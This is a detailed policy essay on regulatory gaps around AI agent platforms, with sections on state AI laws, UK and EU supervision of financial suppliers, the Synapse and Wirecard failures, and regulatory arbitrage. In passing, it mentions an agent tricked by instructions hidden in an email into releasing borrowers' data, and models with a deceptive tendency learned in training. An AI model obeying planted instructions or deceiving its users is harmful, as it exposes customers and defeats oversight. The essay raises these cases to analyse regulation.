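Only the attorney general can enforce these disclosure duties and consumer rights. Until 2030, a firm normally gets 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks correction is possible. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. That may be enough to write some rules and answer complaints, but it is hardly enough to inspect the systems that lenders, landlords and employers use across a state.

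### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's January 2026 governance framework for agentic AI describes responsibilities for several layers of the stack. Some of its recommendations apply to agent platforms, such as limiting which tools and data an agent can reach. But the framework is voluntary, so a platform can ignore it without penalty, and it gives supervisors no new power to inspect the platform. A bank or other large customer might still write the recommendations into its contracts.

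| Law or framework | What brings a firm in | Main firms with duties | Agent platform that trains no model and makes no decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Model developer | No duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same thresholds | Model developer | No duties |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Using or supplying a system that materially influences a consequential decision | Operator and its suppliers | Duties only if it supplies its software for such decisions |
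| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | None by law | Recommendations only |

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law could override some of these state rules, but Congress has not yet passed such a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes attempts to override them up to late November. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a federal regulatory scheme pre-empts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the Commission has no power to pre-empt state law.

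The main proposals in Congress come from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Their FRONTIER Act would bar "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still make rules for deployers and users.

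The bill therefore threatens California's approach more than Colorado's. On 19 November, however, Trahan called for a version that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast also discusses what would happen if courts read "developer" broadly. If the word included firms that build agents from other companies' models, states might be unable to regulate agent platforms in those three areas.

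### The case for regulating the whole developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to companies based on the characteristics of the company, regardless of a particular model's features or uses. They wrote before SB 53 passed, and their main example of a model-based law is an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which also used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

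Soon after the governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more computing power and time to work on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A rule that counts only the computing power used in training would not capture gains that come from using more of it to answer each question.

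Even the computing used for training is hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run, or keep updating a model after release, and lawmakers have to decide whether the computing counts in each case. SB 53 settles part of this by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it leaves out the computing used to run the model, which was important for o1.

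Ball and Ramakrishnan's more important argument is that many risks do not come from any single model. A developer might let foreign spies steal a secret training method, or fail to notice a saboteur among its staff. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. This does not usually happen to a drug that has already left the factory.

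One illustrative proposal would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The company might have to disclose regularly any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models and systems it trains, stores or runs. Nobody would need to decide what counts as a new model, whereas SB 53 depends on that question and leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

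SB 53 is partly entity-based, since it adds a revenue test and covers matters such as security and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought that a law combining a compute trigger with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step. Their spending test has a clear advantage over California's revenue test, which would place only the lighter duties on a start-up with $2 billion from investors, no product and almost no revenue, however powerful the model it was training.

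Compute thresholds have advantages too. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that large training runs need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track, and that the scale of a run has given a rough forecast of the model's capabilities. BSA objects to thresholds based on either computing or money, arguing that neither corresponds to risk. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to commission a federal definition based on dangerous capabilities.

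That sounds better suited to the purpose, but Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that it would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities. This is a strong argument for keeping a crude number that a company cannot change by testing less. When California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions, starting by 1 January 2027, it must consider how easily outsiders can verify them.

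Ball and Ramakrishnan are less convincing on smaller developers. They accept that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for how to regulate those. (They are more confident that the law could deal with a company that split its spending among subsidiaries.)

### The case for regulating uses

The opposing argument is that the firm using the system is better placed to help the person harmed. A rejected loan applicant in Denver needs an explanation, a chance to correct mistakes and someone who can reconsider the decision. The lender can provide all three, while the model developer may not know that the lender exists. Reed and colleagues also note that users understand best how they will use an AI system.

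A use-based rule also covers systems that would never reach a compute threshold. A lender can refuse loans unfairly using a small scoring model just as it can using a large one. The rule also does not go out of date when developers change how they train models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the firms using a model can rarely detect or correct a tendency to deceive that it acquired in training. They also think use-based rules can cost more, because far more companies have to comply. Their example is a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs and services. An employer might have had to write one just for advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chose who saw the ad.

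Colorado's new law largely avoids that problem. It excludes advertising, search, routine scheduling and clerical uses, and it requires no impact assessment. But it does this in large part by weakening protection, since no one has to test the Denver lender's agent for discrimination before it screens its first applicant. The law also does not help with deception learned in training, which a notice to the applicant would not reveal.

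The two approaches mostly address different harms, so having one is a poor reason to reject the other. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not ask lawmakers to choose between them. Their proposal does not cover systems built for narrow tasks, such as processing insurance claims, and they accept that some rules on uses may be justified.

### The platform between developer and user

Neither kind of law reliably covers the firm that gives a model its tools and credentials. Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise that risks increasingly come from "scaffolding", the software around a model, as well as from the model itself. But their sample wording counts only spending on research meant to develop or train advanced models. A platform that spent $2 billion a year on agent software but trained no such model would not be covered.

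The most widely used AI systems are expected to be built and controlled mainly by frontier developers, or by firms acting for them. This is true of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, but less so of HubSpot's business agents, which run on OpenAI's models.

A later proposal in Lawfare has a similar limit. It describes an industry body whose rules would have the force of law, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. The rules would bind all frontier developers, but they would not cover an independent platform on that basis.

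Rules on how AI is used reach the platform mainly through its customers, and small customers have little power to bargain with it. Many failures on a platform also don't involve a decision about a person as Colorado's law defines it. For example, an agent that spends a customer's savings on the wrong goods has not decided whether she qualifies for a loan or a job.

The platform controls which accounts the agent can reach and how much it can spend, and a general-purpose platform can do this without owing any duty under the three state laws. A defender of the present laws could say that the model developer can cut off a careless platform and the operator can choose another, but they can usually do so only after learning of a problem.

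## How supervisors reach suppliers that hold no licence

Banks bought software and data processing from outside firms long before AI agents existed, so financial supervisors already have ways to reach a platform or model developer that needs no licence. They usually work through the licensed firm, which stays responsible for whatever it buys and passes their demands on to its suppliers by contract. Since 2025 the EU and the UK have also been able to oversee a few large suppliers directly, by designating them as critical third parties because many financial firms depend on them.

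### The buyer answers for the supplier

Suppose a small building society buys an agent that helps borrowers who have fallen behind on their mortgages. The agent can explain the options, agree a payment break or extend the loan. An integrator built it on a second firm's platform, which calls a third firm's model. The building society is the operator, and the only one of the four firms authorised by the FCA.

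Under the FCA's outsourcing rules, a firm that hands an important function to a supplier remains fully responsible for it. If the agent treats borrowers unfairly, the society is in breach just as if its own staff had done so. The law firm WilmerHale, in *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), summarises the FCA's view as that being unable to explain how a model reached its answers does not excuse non-compliance.

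The society therefore has a strong reason to control its supplier, and it does so mainly through the contract. The usual clauses were written for ordinary software, and each is harder to apply to an AI model.

| Clause | What it gives the building society | The difficulty with an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and access | The society and its regulator can inspect records and premises | An inspector can check security and how the supplier approves changes, but cannot tell from the weights how the model will treat a borrower in arrears |
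| Incident notice | Warning of outages and security breaches within a fixed time | The supplier may not regard a change in the model's answers as an incident |
| Notice of changes | A chance to test a new version before borrowers use it | The supplier may withdraw the old version whatever the tests show |
| Exit plan | Time, data and help to move to another supplier | Connecting a new model may take a day, but it will behave differently, so testing starts again |

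The UK's senior managers regime also makes a named executive responsible for each main part of a firm's business. If the firm breaks a rule in that executive's area, the FCA can fine or ban the executive, but it has to show that the executive did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken.

The meaning of "reasonable steps" is much less clear when another company can change the model overnight. Mills found that no firm wanted to change the principle of senior manager accountability, but many were working out how to comply as they automate more. He expects managers to find it harder to prove they took reasonable steps, or to find where an error came from, when several firms' systems contribute to one decision.

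An executive can at least have the agent tested before launch and monitored afterwards, but many firms do not seem to be doing the monitoring. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. Of these, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported monitoring their systems continuously. If a firm does not notice for six months that its agent has changed, having a policy is a weak defence for its manager.

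### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

Firms have asked for more help with these rules. The House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended at the start of 2026 that the FCA publish practical guidance on AI by the end of the year. The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October, which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, its contact with industry and firms' experiments in its AI Lab.

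The examples add no new rules. According to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), they cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The building society's agent involves all of these, since people in mortgage arrears are often vulnerable and the society depends on suppliers to run the agent. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

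O'Hanlon (2026) reported the next day, in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, that the FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers. The FCA returned to the subject of agents at the end of November, when it told firms that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*. The society could set such a limit by letting its agent agree a payment break of up to three months and sending anything longer to staff.

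David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the October findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that other lawyers expect the FCA to follow up with supervision and enforcement over failings it detected at more than 200 firms. If both are right, some firms could face enforcement over standards they found hard to identify in advance.

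But industry was divided on what it wanted. In *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, the trade body TheCityUK told the regulator that its members needed clarity where supply chains are complex and technology providers are unregulated. Some in the industry wanted worked scenarios, while others feared that these would become rules. Published examples are a fair compromise, but they bind the building society and not its suppliers. Under a warning about overreliance, the society is expected to depend less on its model developer but gains no more power over that developer.

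### Where contracts stop working

The indirect route matters more as firms use more third-party AI. In the same survey, third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms consider highly material, the share rose from 35% to 53%. The regulators caution that different firms answered in different years. About a third of respondents said that limited transparency into external systems held back their use of third-party AI.

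The most obvious weakness is unequal bargaining power. A large bank may persuade a model developer to accept an inspection or keep an old version running for an extra year. The building society buys a tiny share of the developer's output, probably on standard terms, and has few alternatives. Firms told Mills that they depend on a core group of American models and a handful of large cloud companies. The building society can always refuse to buy, and a supervisor could say that a firm unable to get adequate terms should not use the product, but applying that rule strictly would leave good AI tools to the largest banks.

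Small firms can partly overcome this problem by sharing an auditor or accepting an independent certificate. Both work well for security, where forty customers want the same thing checked. They work less well for checking the model's behaviour, because the society needs to know how the model treats its own borrowers under its own instructions.

Even when suppliers are willing to report problems, a long chain of contracts can delay the news. The society has a contract with the integrator, the integrator with the platform, and the platform with the model developer. Suppose each contract allows 24 hours to report a problem. If every firm uses its full day, the society learns of a fault three days after the developer found it. EU rules require a bank to report a major technology incident to its supervisor no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, but that period starts only when the bank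 learns of the incident. Every firm in the chain could therefore meet its deadline while the agent spent three days making bad arrangements with borrowers.

A contract can require each supplier to secure the same rights from its own suppliers, and EU rules call for this for important functions. But an audit right that passes through three companies is only as strong as the weakest of the three contracts, and the society may never see two of them.

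Supervisors cannot use supply contracts to reach an agent's provider when the customer brings her own agent. If a borrower tells a general-purpose assistant to negotiate with the society, the society has not bought or outsourced anything. It can refuse to deal with the assistant or limit what the assistant may do, but it cannot inspect the company behind it. Mills recommends that the FCA lead work on conditions for such agents, including a verifiable, limited mandate that the customer can revoke, and he favours developing them within the FCA's programme on sharing financial data. A bank could then turn away agents that did not meet the conditions, so supervision would again work through the bank, with an admission rule in place of a supply contract.

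### Synapse and the missing ledger

The 2024 collapse of Synapse Financial Technologies shows how the indirect route can fail even where contracts exist. Synapse made software that connected financial apps to banks. A customer who opened an account through an app such as Yotta dealt only with the app, while her money went to one of several partner banks, usually into a pooled account with other customers' money. The pooled account showed only a total. Synapse kept the ledger of how much belonged to each customer, and the apps relied on it for the balances they displayed.

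State and federal authorities supervised the banks, but neither Synapse nor the apps were banks. Synapse did own a registered securities broker, and in late 2023 it moved many customers into a programme run by that broker, which added another set of records. Federal banking agencies can legally examine the services a supplier performs for a bank, including Synapse's, but in practice they relied largely on the banks to manage Synapse.

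Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May, during a dispute over money, it cut off one of its main partners, Evolve Bank & Trust, from its systems. Evolve could no longer tell who owned what, so it froze the accounts. More than 100,000 people lost access to about $265 million.

The court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), as trustee. She reported in June that the banks held about $180 million for these customers, which left a gap of $85 million. She later estimated the gap at $65 million to $96 million, because Synapse's records did not match the banks' and the bankrupt company had no money for a full reconciliation. Synapse and Evolve blamed each other. Federal deposit insurance did not cover the loss because it pays out only when a bank fails, and none had.

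The authorities acted mostly against the firms they already supervised. In June 2024 the Federal Reserve ordered Evolve to improve its control of its partnerships with financial apps. Its examiners had found in 2023 that Evolve lacked an effective framework for managing the risks of these partnerships. The Federal Reserve said the order was separate from the Synapse bankruptcy. In September the FDIC proposed that banks holding pooled accounts of this kind should keep records of each owner's balance and reconcile them daily. A bank could still let another company keep the records, but only if the bank had direct and continuous access to them, even if that company became insolvent. The proposal put the new duties on the bank and did not create a licence for companies like Synapse.

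In August 2025, fifteen months after the accounts froze, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accused Synapse itself of failing to keep adequate records and agreed a penalty of $1. The token penalty was meant to make victims eligible for money from a fund that the Bureau fills with other companies' fines.

Supervisors had therefore identified a weakness at the licensed firm before the collapse, and customers still lost their money. Evolve's formal responsibility did not help it work out who owned the deposits once someone else held the only usable ledger. An operator can get into the same position with an agent if the platform keeps the only record of what customers authorised and what the agent did. The FDIC's remedy is easy to apply here. The building society should keep its own copy of those logs, updated daily, and check that it can read them without the platform's help.

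The comparison is limited. Most agent platforms do not record who owns pooled deposits, so people would rarely lose their savings if one failed. The comparison fits best where agents use wallets or standing payment mandates.

### Designating critical suppliers

A single bank can do little about a supplier that the whole industry depends on. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, made this point in International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*, warning that one provider's failure could spread widely if thousands of firms rely on it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, and the UK's critical third party regime both let authorities deal with such suppliers directly.

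| | EU (DORA) | UK critical third party regime |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and markets | The Treasury |
| Main test | The effect of a large-scale failure on financial services, how important the dependent firms are, whether they use the supplier for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it | Failure or disruption could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system |
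| Who oversees | One of the three authorities takes the lead for each supplier | The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA jointly |
| Main powers | Demand information, inspect premises, make recommendations | Make rules, demand information, commission expert reviews, give directions |
| Sanctions | Daily penalties for obstruction; as a last resort, financial firms may have to stop using the supplier | Public censure; conditions or a ban on serving financial firms |

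An EU authority can impose a daily penalty on a supplier of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with €36.5 billion in annual revenue, that is up to €1 million a day, or roughly €180 million in total. The penalty applies when a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, but not when it rejects a recommendation. In that case, national supervisors would have to press banks to stop using the supplier. They could hardly carry out that threat quickly, because the supplier was designated for being so hard to replace.

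UK regulators' rules bind a designated supplier directly, but the regulators cannot fine it. The supplier must report serious incidents, test how it would cope with severe disruption, and assess its own compliance every year.

Banks remain responsible under both regimes. The building society must still check its suppliers, including any on the list, and plan for their failure.

### Who is on the lists

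The European authorities published their first list in November 2025, with 19 suppliers including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP and Bloomberg. The UK Treasury first designated the European or British companies of four cloud providers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with effect from 13 July 2026. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The law does not limit the number of designations, but the government expects it to remain small.

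No stand-alone model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is on the EU's first list or among the nine British designations. Some designated companies, notably Google, belong to groups that also train models. However, UK oversight covers only specific systemic services, so it does not necessarily extend to those models. For example, Google Cloud's data centres could be a systemic service while Google's Gemini models were not.

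One reason for the absence is that financial firms do not yet depend on models as heavily as on cloud computing. The three largest providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships in the Bank of England and FCA survey. Although 80% of the firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed agents, only 2% had given them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. If every agent stopped tomorrow, work at most banks would probably slow for a week, but financial stability would not be threatened. That could change quickly if banks cut the staff who could do the work by hand.

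Synapse would probably have escaped designation too, because its failure was a disaster for thousands of households but did not endanger the American financial system. Designation therefore cannot fill the gap that contracts leave around small and medium-sized suppliers, and most agent platforms are likely to be that size.

### Can outage rules deal with bad behaviour?

Designation was built for suppliers that stop working, but an agent can do serious harm while its software runs normally. The Express Tribune's *UK to regulate cloud service providers Microsoft, Google and others* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the aim of designation as reducing the risks from cyber attacks and technology outages.

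Suppose a model update makes the building society's agent extend loans too often, giving borrowers five more years to repay when many needed only a short break. A borrower who owes £150,000 at 5% over 20 years pays about £990 a month. Over 25 years she pays about £877 a month, so she feels better off, but her total repayment rises from about £237,600 to £263,100. If the agent does this to 400 such borrowers before anyone notices, together they will pay roughly £10 million extra.

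Under UK resilience rules, the society must decide how long its important services could be interrupted before customers suffered intolerable harm. This service was never interrupted, so the society would have stayed within its limit. The model developer's records would show no downtime, and £10 million spread across 400 households over 25 years would not threaten the financial system.

DORA's definition of an incident is similarly limited, since the event must compromise the security of a firm's systems. If a fraudster hid instructions in an email that tricked the agent into releasing borrowers' data, the definition would very probably cover it. If the agent gave poor advice, the definition would not cover it, although the borrower might be worse off than after the data release.

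The usual remedies for an outage can make things worse when an agent is harming people. They put restoring the service first, but a harmful agent should stay off until someone has found the fault. Switching to a spare supplier may not help either, because rival models may share the same bad tendency. Mills warns that firms relying on the same or similar models may behave alike, which leads to herding and narrows the range of outcomes for consumers.

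Still, many of the same tools are useful for both kinds of failure. Regulators need a map of which firms depend on which model, and the power to demand information from the model's developer. They could extend scenario tests from "the model is unavailable for two days" to "the model has been giving borrowers the wrong answer for two months". Incident reports would need a broader trigger, such as an unexplained shift in the agent's decisions on a fixed set of test cases. Mills suggests a shared response plan for AI incidents that affect several firms, and points out that such an incident might be widespread without being systemic. The present designation test handles that kind of incident worst.

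### Widening the regime, or regulating an activity

Mills recommends that the FCA consider asking the government for stronger powers under the critical third party regime, which he describes as currently limited to systemic issues. He does not draft a new test for which suppliers the regime should cover. A wider regime might let the FCA examine a model developer whose product influenced many consumers' financial decisions, even if its failure would not endanger the financial system.

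Examining the model's developer would reach a firm that has little reason to negotiate with a building society. It would also make a financial regulator responsible for judging a general-purpose model that people use mostly for other things, and the developer could reasonably ask whether regulators of medicine, law and education would examine it next. Examining the developer would not have been enough to protect the 400 borrowers, because the harm also depended on the society's instructions and its failure to require staff approval.

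Mills also wants the FCA to have direct powers under the designated activities regime and to make more use of it. Parliament created the regime in 2023 to regulate activities without requiring full authorisation. The Treasury designates an activity, and the FCA can then write rules for anyone who carries it on. For example, an investor does not need a licence just to sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, but must follow the rules. Mills would also give the FCA direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which the competition authority currently enforces.

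This regime is better suited to addressing harmful behaviour than critical third party designation, because it can regulate conduct and has no size threshold. The Treasury might designate "ranking mortgages for consumers by automated means". The FCA could then require any company that does so, including the developer of a general-purpose assistant, to disclose commission and keep records of its rankings. The regime would be harder to use against a firm that only trains models, because a designated activity must relate to financial markets or to financial products and investments, and training a language model is not specific to finance.

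Under the lighter approach, nobody checks a firm before it starts. The FCA may not know which companies are carrying on the activity, because they don't have to apply for a licence, and it has no licence to withdraw if one of them breaks the rules. These weaknesses matter less for a company that ranks mortgages than for one that stores millions of customers' bank credentials, where an inspection after launch could come too late.

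Mills proposes that the FCA prepare such tools in advance and step up its response if there is evidence of consumer harm, distorted markets or regulatory arbitrage. The best evidence of harm from a general-purpose assistant would be the record of what it recommended, which the developer holds. The FCA would probably need the power to see that record before it could show that stronger rules were justified.

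## How firms arrange themselves to stay outside

A firm can sometimes avoid regulatory supervision by changing its contracts, partners, size or the way it describes itself. Payments and banking firms have done all of these. AI firms have tried a few, and the rest are so far only predicted.

### Why business moves to the unregulated side

The legal scholar Victor Fleischer published an influential account of regulatory arbitrage in 2010. According to its abstract (*Fleischer* 2010, on TaxProf Blog), firms look for deals whose legal treatment differs from what their economics would suggest, then restructure them to reduce regulatory costs while keeping the economics much the same. This closely describes a marketplace that redrafts its terms to represent only sellers but still holds the same money for the same month.

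Regulatory arbitrage can bring large savings, but several constraints limit how often firms use it. The law professor Elizabeth Pollman's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) lists those that Fleischer identified: legal, professional, ethical and political constraints, and transaction costs. For example, a restructured deal may be awkward to run, or a law firm may refuse to put its name to it. Pollman's *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* adds a company's need for public acceptance and the bundling of laws with resources. Bundling matters a good deal for AI agents because a company can move its headquarters fairly easily but cannot sell to British customers without accepting at least some British law.

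During the financial crisis, the economist Charles Goodhart argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that regulation which "actually bites" penalises firms inside the boundary compared with those just outside it, so business flows outwards. Suppose two agent platforms store customers' card details, but only one needs a licence, which costs it £3 per customer a year. The licensed platform must charge more or earn less than its rival. As customers move to the cheaper platform, more of their card details end up with a company that nobody inspects.

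Stricter rules therefore make the boundary harder to maintain. Extending the rules to the rival platform would help, but would also create a new boundary elsewhere. Goodhart accepted that people will criticise any boundary as unfair or inefficient, and that they will be partly right. *Border problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) describes a second porous boundary, between countries with different rules.

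### Calling the company a technology firm

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, bought a small bank in 2006 and joined the DAX, Germany's index of leading shares, in September 2018. BaFin supervised the bank. The parent company, Wirecard AG, presented itself as a technology company and owned many other businesses that processed card payments around the world.

BaFin's banking supervisors could have overseen the whole Wirecard group if its parent had counted as a financial holding company, roughly a company whose subsidiaries are mainly banks and other financial firms. BaFin and Germany's central bank considered this in 2017 and decided the parent did not qualify. They kept treating it as a technology company, so banking supervision centred on Wirecard Bank.

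Wirecard attributed most of its reported profit to partner firms that it said processed payments for its customers in countries where it had no licence. It said these firms owed it commission, which trustees held in Asian bank accounts. In June 2020 its auditor, EY, refused to approve its financial statements because it could not confirm €1.9 billion of this money. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency three days later. The FCA froze Wirecard's British subsidiary, which issued cards for several financial apps, and the apps' customers could not use their money for a few days.

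The classification was only part of the problem, because BaFin also used its other powers badly. As the regulator of German securities markets, it banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares for two months in 2019. It also filed a criminal complaint against *Financial Times* journalists who had reported on the company's accounts. Because BaFin suspected the journalists, it might not have learned much from supervising the parent. Still, group supervision would have given bank inspectors a much better basis for demanding the trustees' statements.

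It is also unclear whether Wirecard designed its group to get this treatment. It benefited from a label that the authorities had examined and accepted, which is not quite arbitrage.

German lawmakers responded in 2021 by giving BaFin stronger powers to examine listed companies' accounts. The same law let BaFin give orders directly to firms that do important outsourced work for banks. In 2024 the EU rewrote its definition of a financial holding company. However a company describes itself, the main test is now whether financial subsidiaries and similar activities account for more than half of the group's equity, assets, revenue, staff or another indicator that the supervisor considers relevant.

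An AI company could adopt a similar structure by putting its payments licence in a small subsidiary and running the agent, the credentials and the customer relationship from an unlicensed parent. Part of this structure already exists at X, which belongs to the same group as the model developer xAI and holds its American money transmission licences in a subsidiary called X Payments. This is an ordinary way to organise a licensed business, and nothing suggests that X uses it to avoid supervision. In November 2026 the FCA warned that calling a company a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation, which shows that it expects firms to try that argument. No public case yet shows an AI agent company avoiding a licence by making it.

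### Splitting the work so that nobody meets the definition

A definition usually describes a whole activity. If two firms each do half of it, both can claim to fall outside the definition. Account information services had this problem under PSD2, and the agreed EU Regulation addresses it by always covering the firm that collects the data.

The clearest legal answer to splitting comes from a dispute about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay, and lenders use its scores to decide on loans. EU data protection law gives people special rights when a company makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself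 an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The court was concerned that people would otherwise lose their protection because the work was split between two companies.

According to Sun and colleagues, Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, made a similar argument when regulators accused it of violating privacy with a system trained on up to three billion images. Clearview replied that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database. It was able to continue operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. The argument probably had little effect on these outcomes, which Sun and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in privacy law.

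With AI agents, a decision could be split among companies that have no contact with each other. Suppose a Spanish lender uses one company's agent to describe an applicant's income, a second company's agent to grade that description from A to E, and its own software to refuse everyone below C. The first company can say it only summarises documents, and the second can say it never sees an application. The lender would claim to use a simple rule with no AI in it. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, the company that produces the grade could still be making the decision. The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act support a similar conclusion, since they cover linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose.

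Splitting is therefore an observed tactic in scoring and face recognition, but only a predicted one in chains of agents. It may also be hard to prove that a split between agents is a tactic, because developers have good engineering reasons to divide a task among several agents.

### Writing the contract to fit

In payments, the main example is marketplaces that redraft their terms to claim the commercial agent exclusion. Pollman gives an example from the technology industry. In 2018 Facebook changed its terms to reduce the exposure of its user data to strict European privacy law. It moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from a contract with its Irish company to one with its American company, and did not have to change the service they used.

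Her other example is Uber, which organised its business so that its drivers would not count as employees. Its British contracts presented each driver as an independent business providing rides to passengers, with Uber as a booking agent. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court rejected this, holding that the written contract was the wrong place to start because employment law exists to protect people who have little say over their contracts. The judges looked instead at who set the fares, who controlled the information about passengers and what happened to drivers who turned down too many trips.

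An agent platform could state in its terms that "the user initiates every payment" and that the platform "merely transmits instructions". To try to qualify as a commercial agent for the buyer, it could also state that the user appoints it to conclude purchases on her behalf. Both clauses might be accurate. If a customer approves each ticket, she initiates the payment in an ordinary sense. The payment clause would be much less convincing if the platform chose the seller, the fare and the moment of purchase without asking her each time.

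No supervisor or court appears to have ruled on such a clause for an AI agent, so this version is a prediction. Supervisors would have more direct evidence than the judges in the Uber case, who had to reconstruct the working relationship from testimony and documents. An agent platform normally logs each step, including whether a person or the software chose the train.

### Partnering with a licensed or exempt firm

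When an American shopper pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays an interchange fee to the bank that issued the card, and usually passes the cost on to the shop. In 2010 Congress passed the Durbin Amendment, which told the Federal Reserve to limit these fees. Banks with less than $10 billion in assets, counting their affiliates, are exempt from the limit.

Federal Reserve's *Average Debit Card Interchange Fee by Payment Card Network* sets out the cap and the fees that networks reported. A large bank may receive 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, and 1 cent more if it qualifies for a fraud-prevention adjustment. On a $50 purchase:

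- Capped fee: $0.21 + (0.0005 × $50) + $0.01 = $0.245.
- Fee at the average exempt rate of 1.21%: 0.0121 × $50 = $0.605.

In 2024, the actual interchange fee averaged 23 cents on covered transactions and 51 cents on exempt ones. Traders in financial markets tend to close a gap like this by buying low and selling high, but a gap created by a rule can last as long as the rule does. According to the Federal Reserve's *Average Interchange Fee per Transaction Chart* (2025), the average covered fee fell from 51 to 24 cents when the cap began in late 2011 and has barely moved since, while the exempt fee has risen from 43 to 51 cents.

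Chime built a business on this gap. It offers current accounts and debit cards through an app, but two banks below the $10 billion line, Bancorp and Stride, hold the deposits and issue the cards. The banks receive the higher fees and share them with Chime. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) estimated that Chime keeps about 1% of what customers spend by debit card, or 50 cents on $50 of groceries. If a large bank issued the card, Chime and the bank would have to split a fee of less than half that amount.

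In the prospectus for its 2025 share sale, Chime told investors that it earns most of its revenue from interchange and depends in part on its partners keeping the exemption. It also warned that its growth could push those partners over the asset limit. Chime's own assets did not count towards the limit, because a partner is not an affiliate.

There is some evidence that business has moved towards small, exempt banks, as Goodhart's theory predicts. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* reports that exempt banks handled 38.8% of debit and prepaid card transactions in 2023, up 6 percentage points since 2011. The figures do not show how much of the increase came from apps like Chime, and these banks may have gained customers for other reasons.

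The exemption is also worth less than the averages suggest. In 2024, exempt banks received 26 cents per payment on card networks that traditionally handled purchases with a PIN, while covered banks received 24 cents. Nearly all of the advantage comes from the other networks, where exempt banks received 61 cents. Shops can choose between at least two networks for each debit payment, and Chime lists this choice among the risks to its revenue.

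Chime's arrangement is lawful, and it has a reasonable defence. In a letter to US regulators, Chime described itself as a service provider that enables its partner banks to offer products to people who mostly earn less than $100,000 a year. Those banks have licences, supervisors and deposit insurance. But Congress exempted small banks, and the benefit, which shops pay for, now also reaches a company that expects 2026 revenue of more than $2.7 billion.

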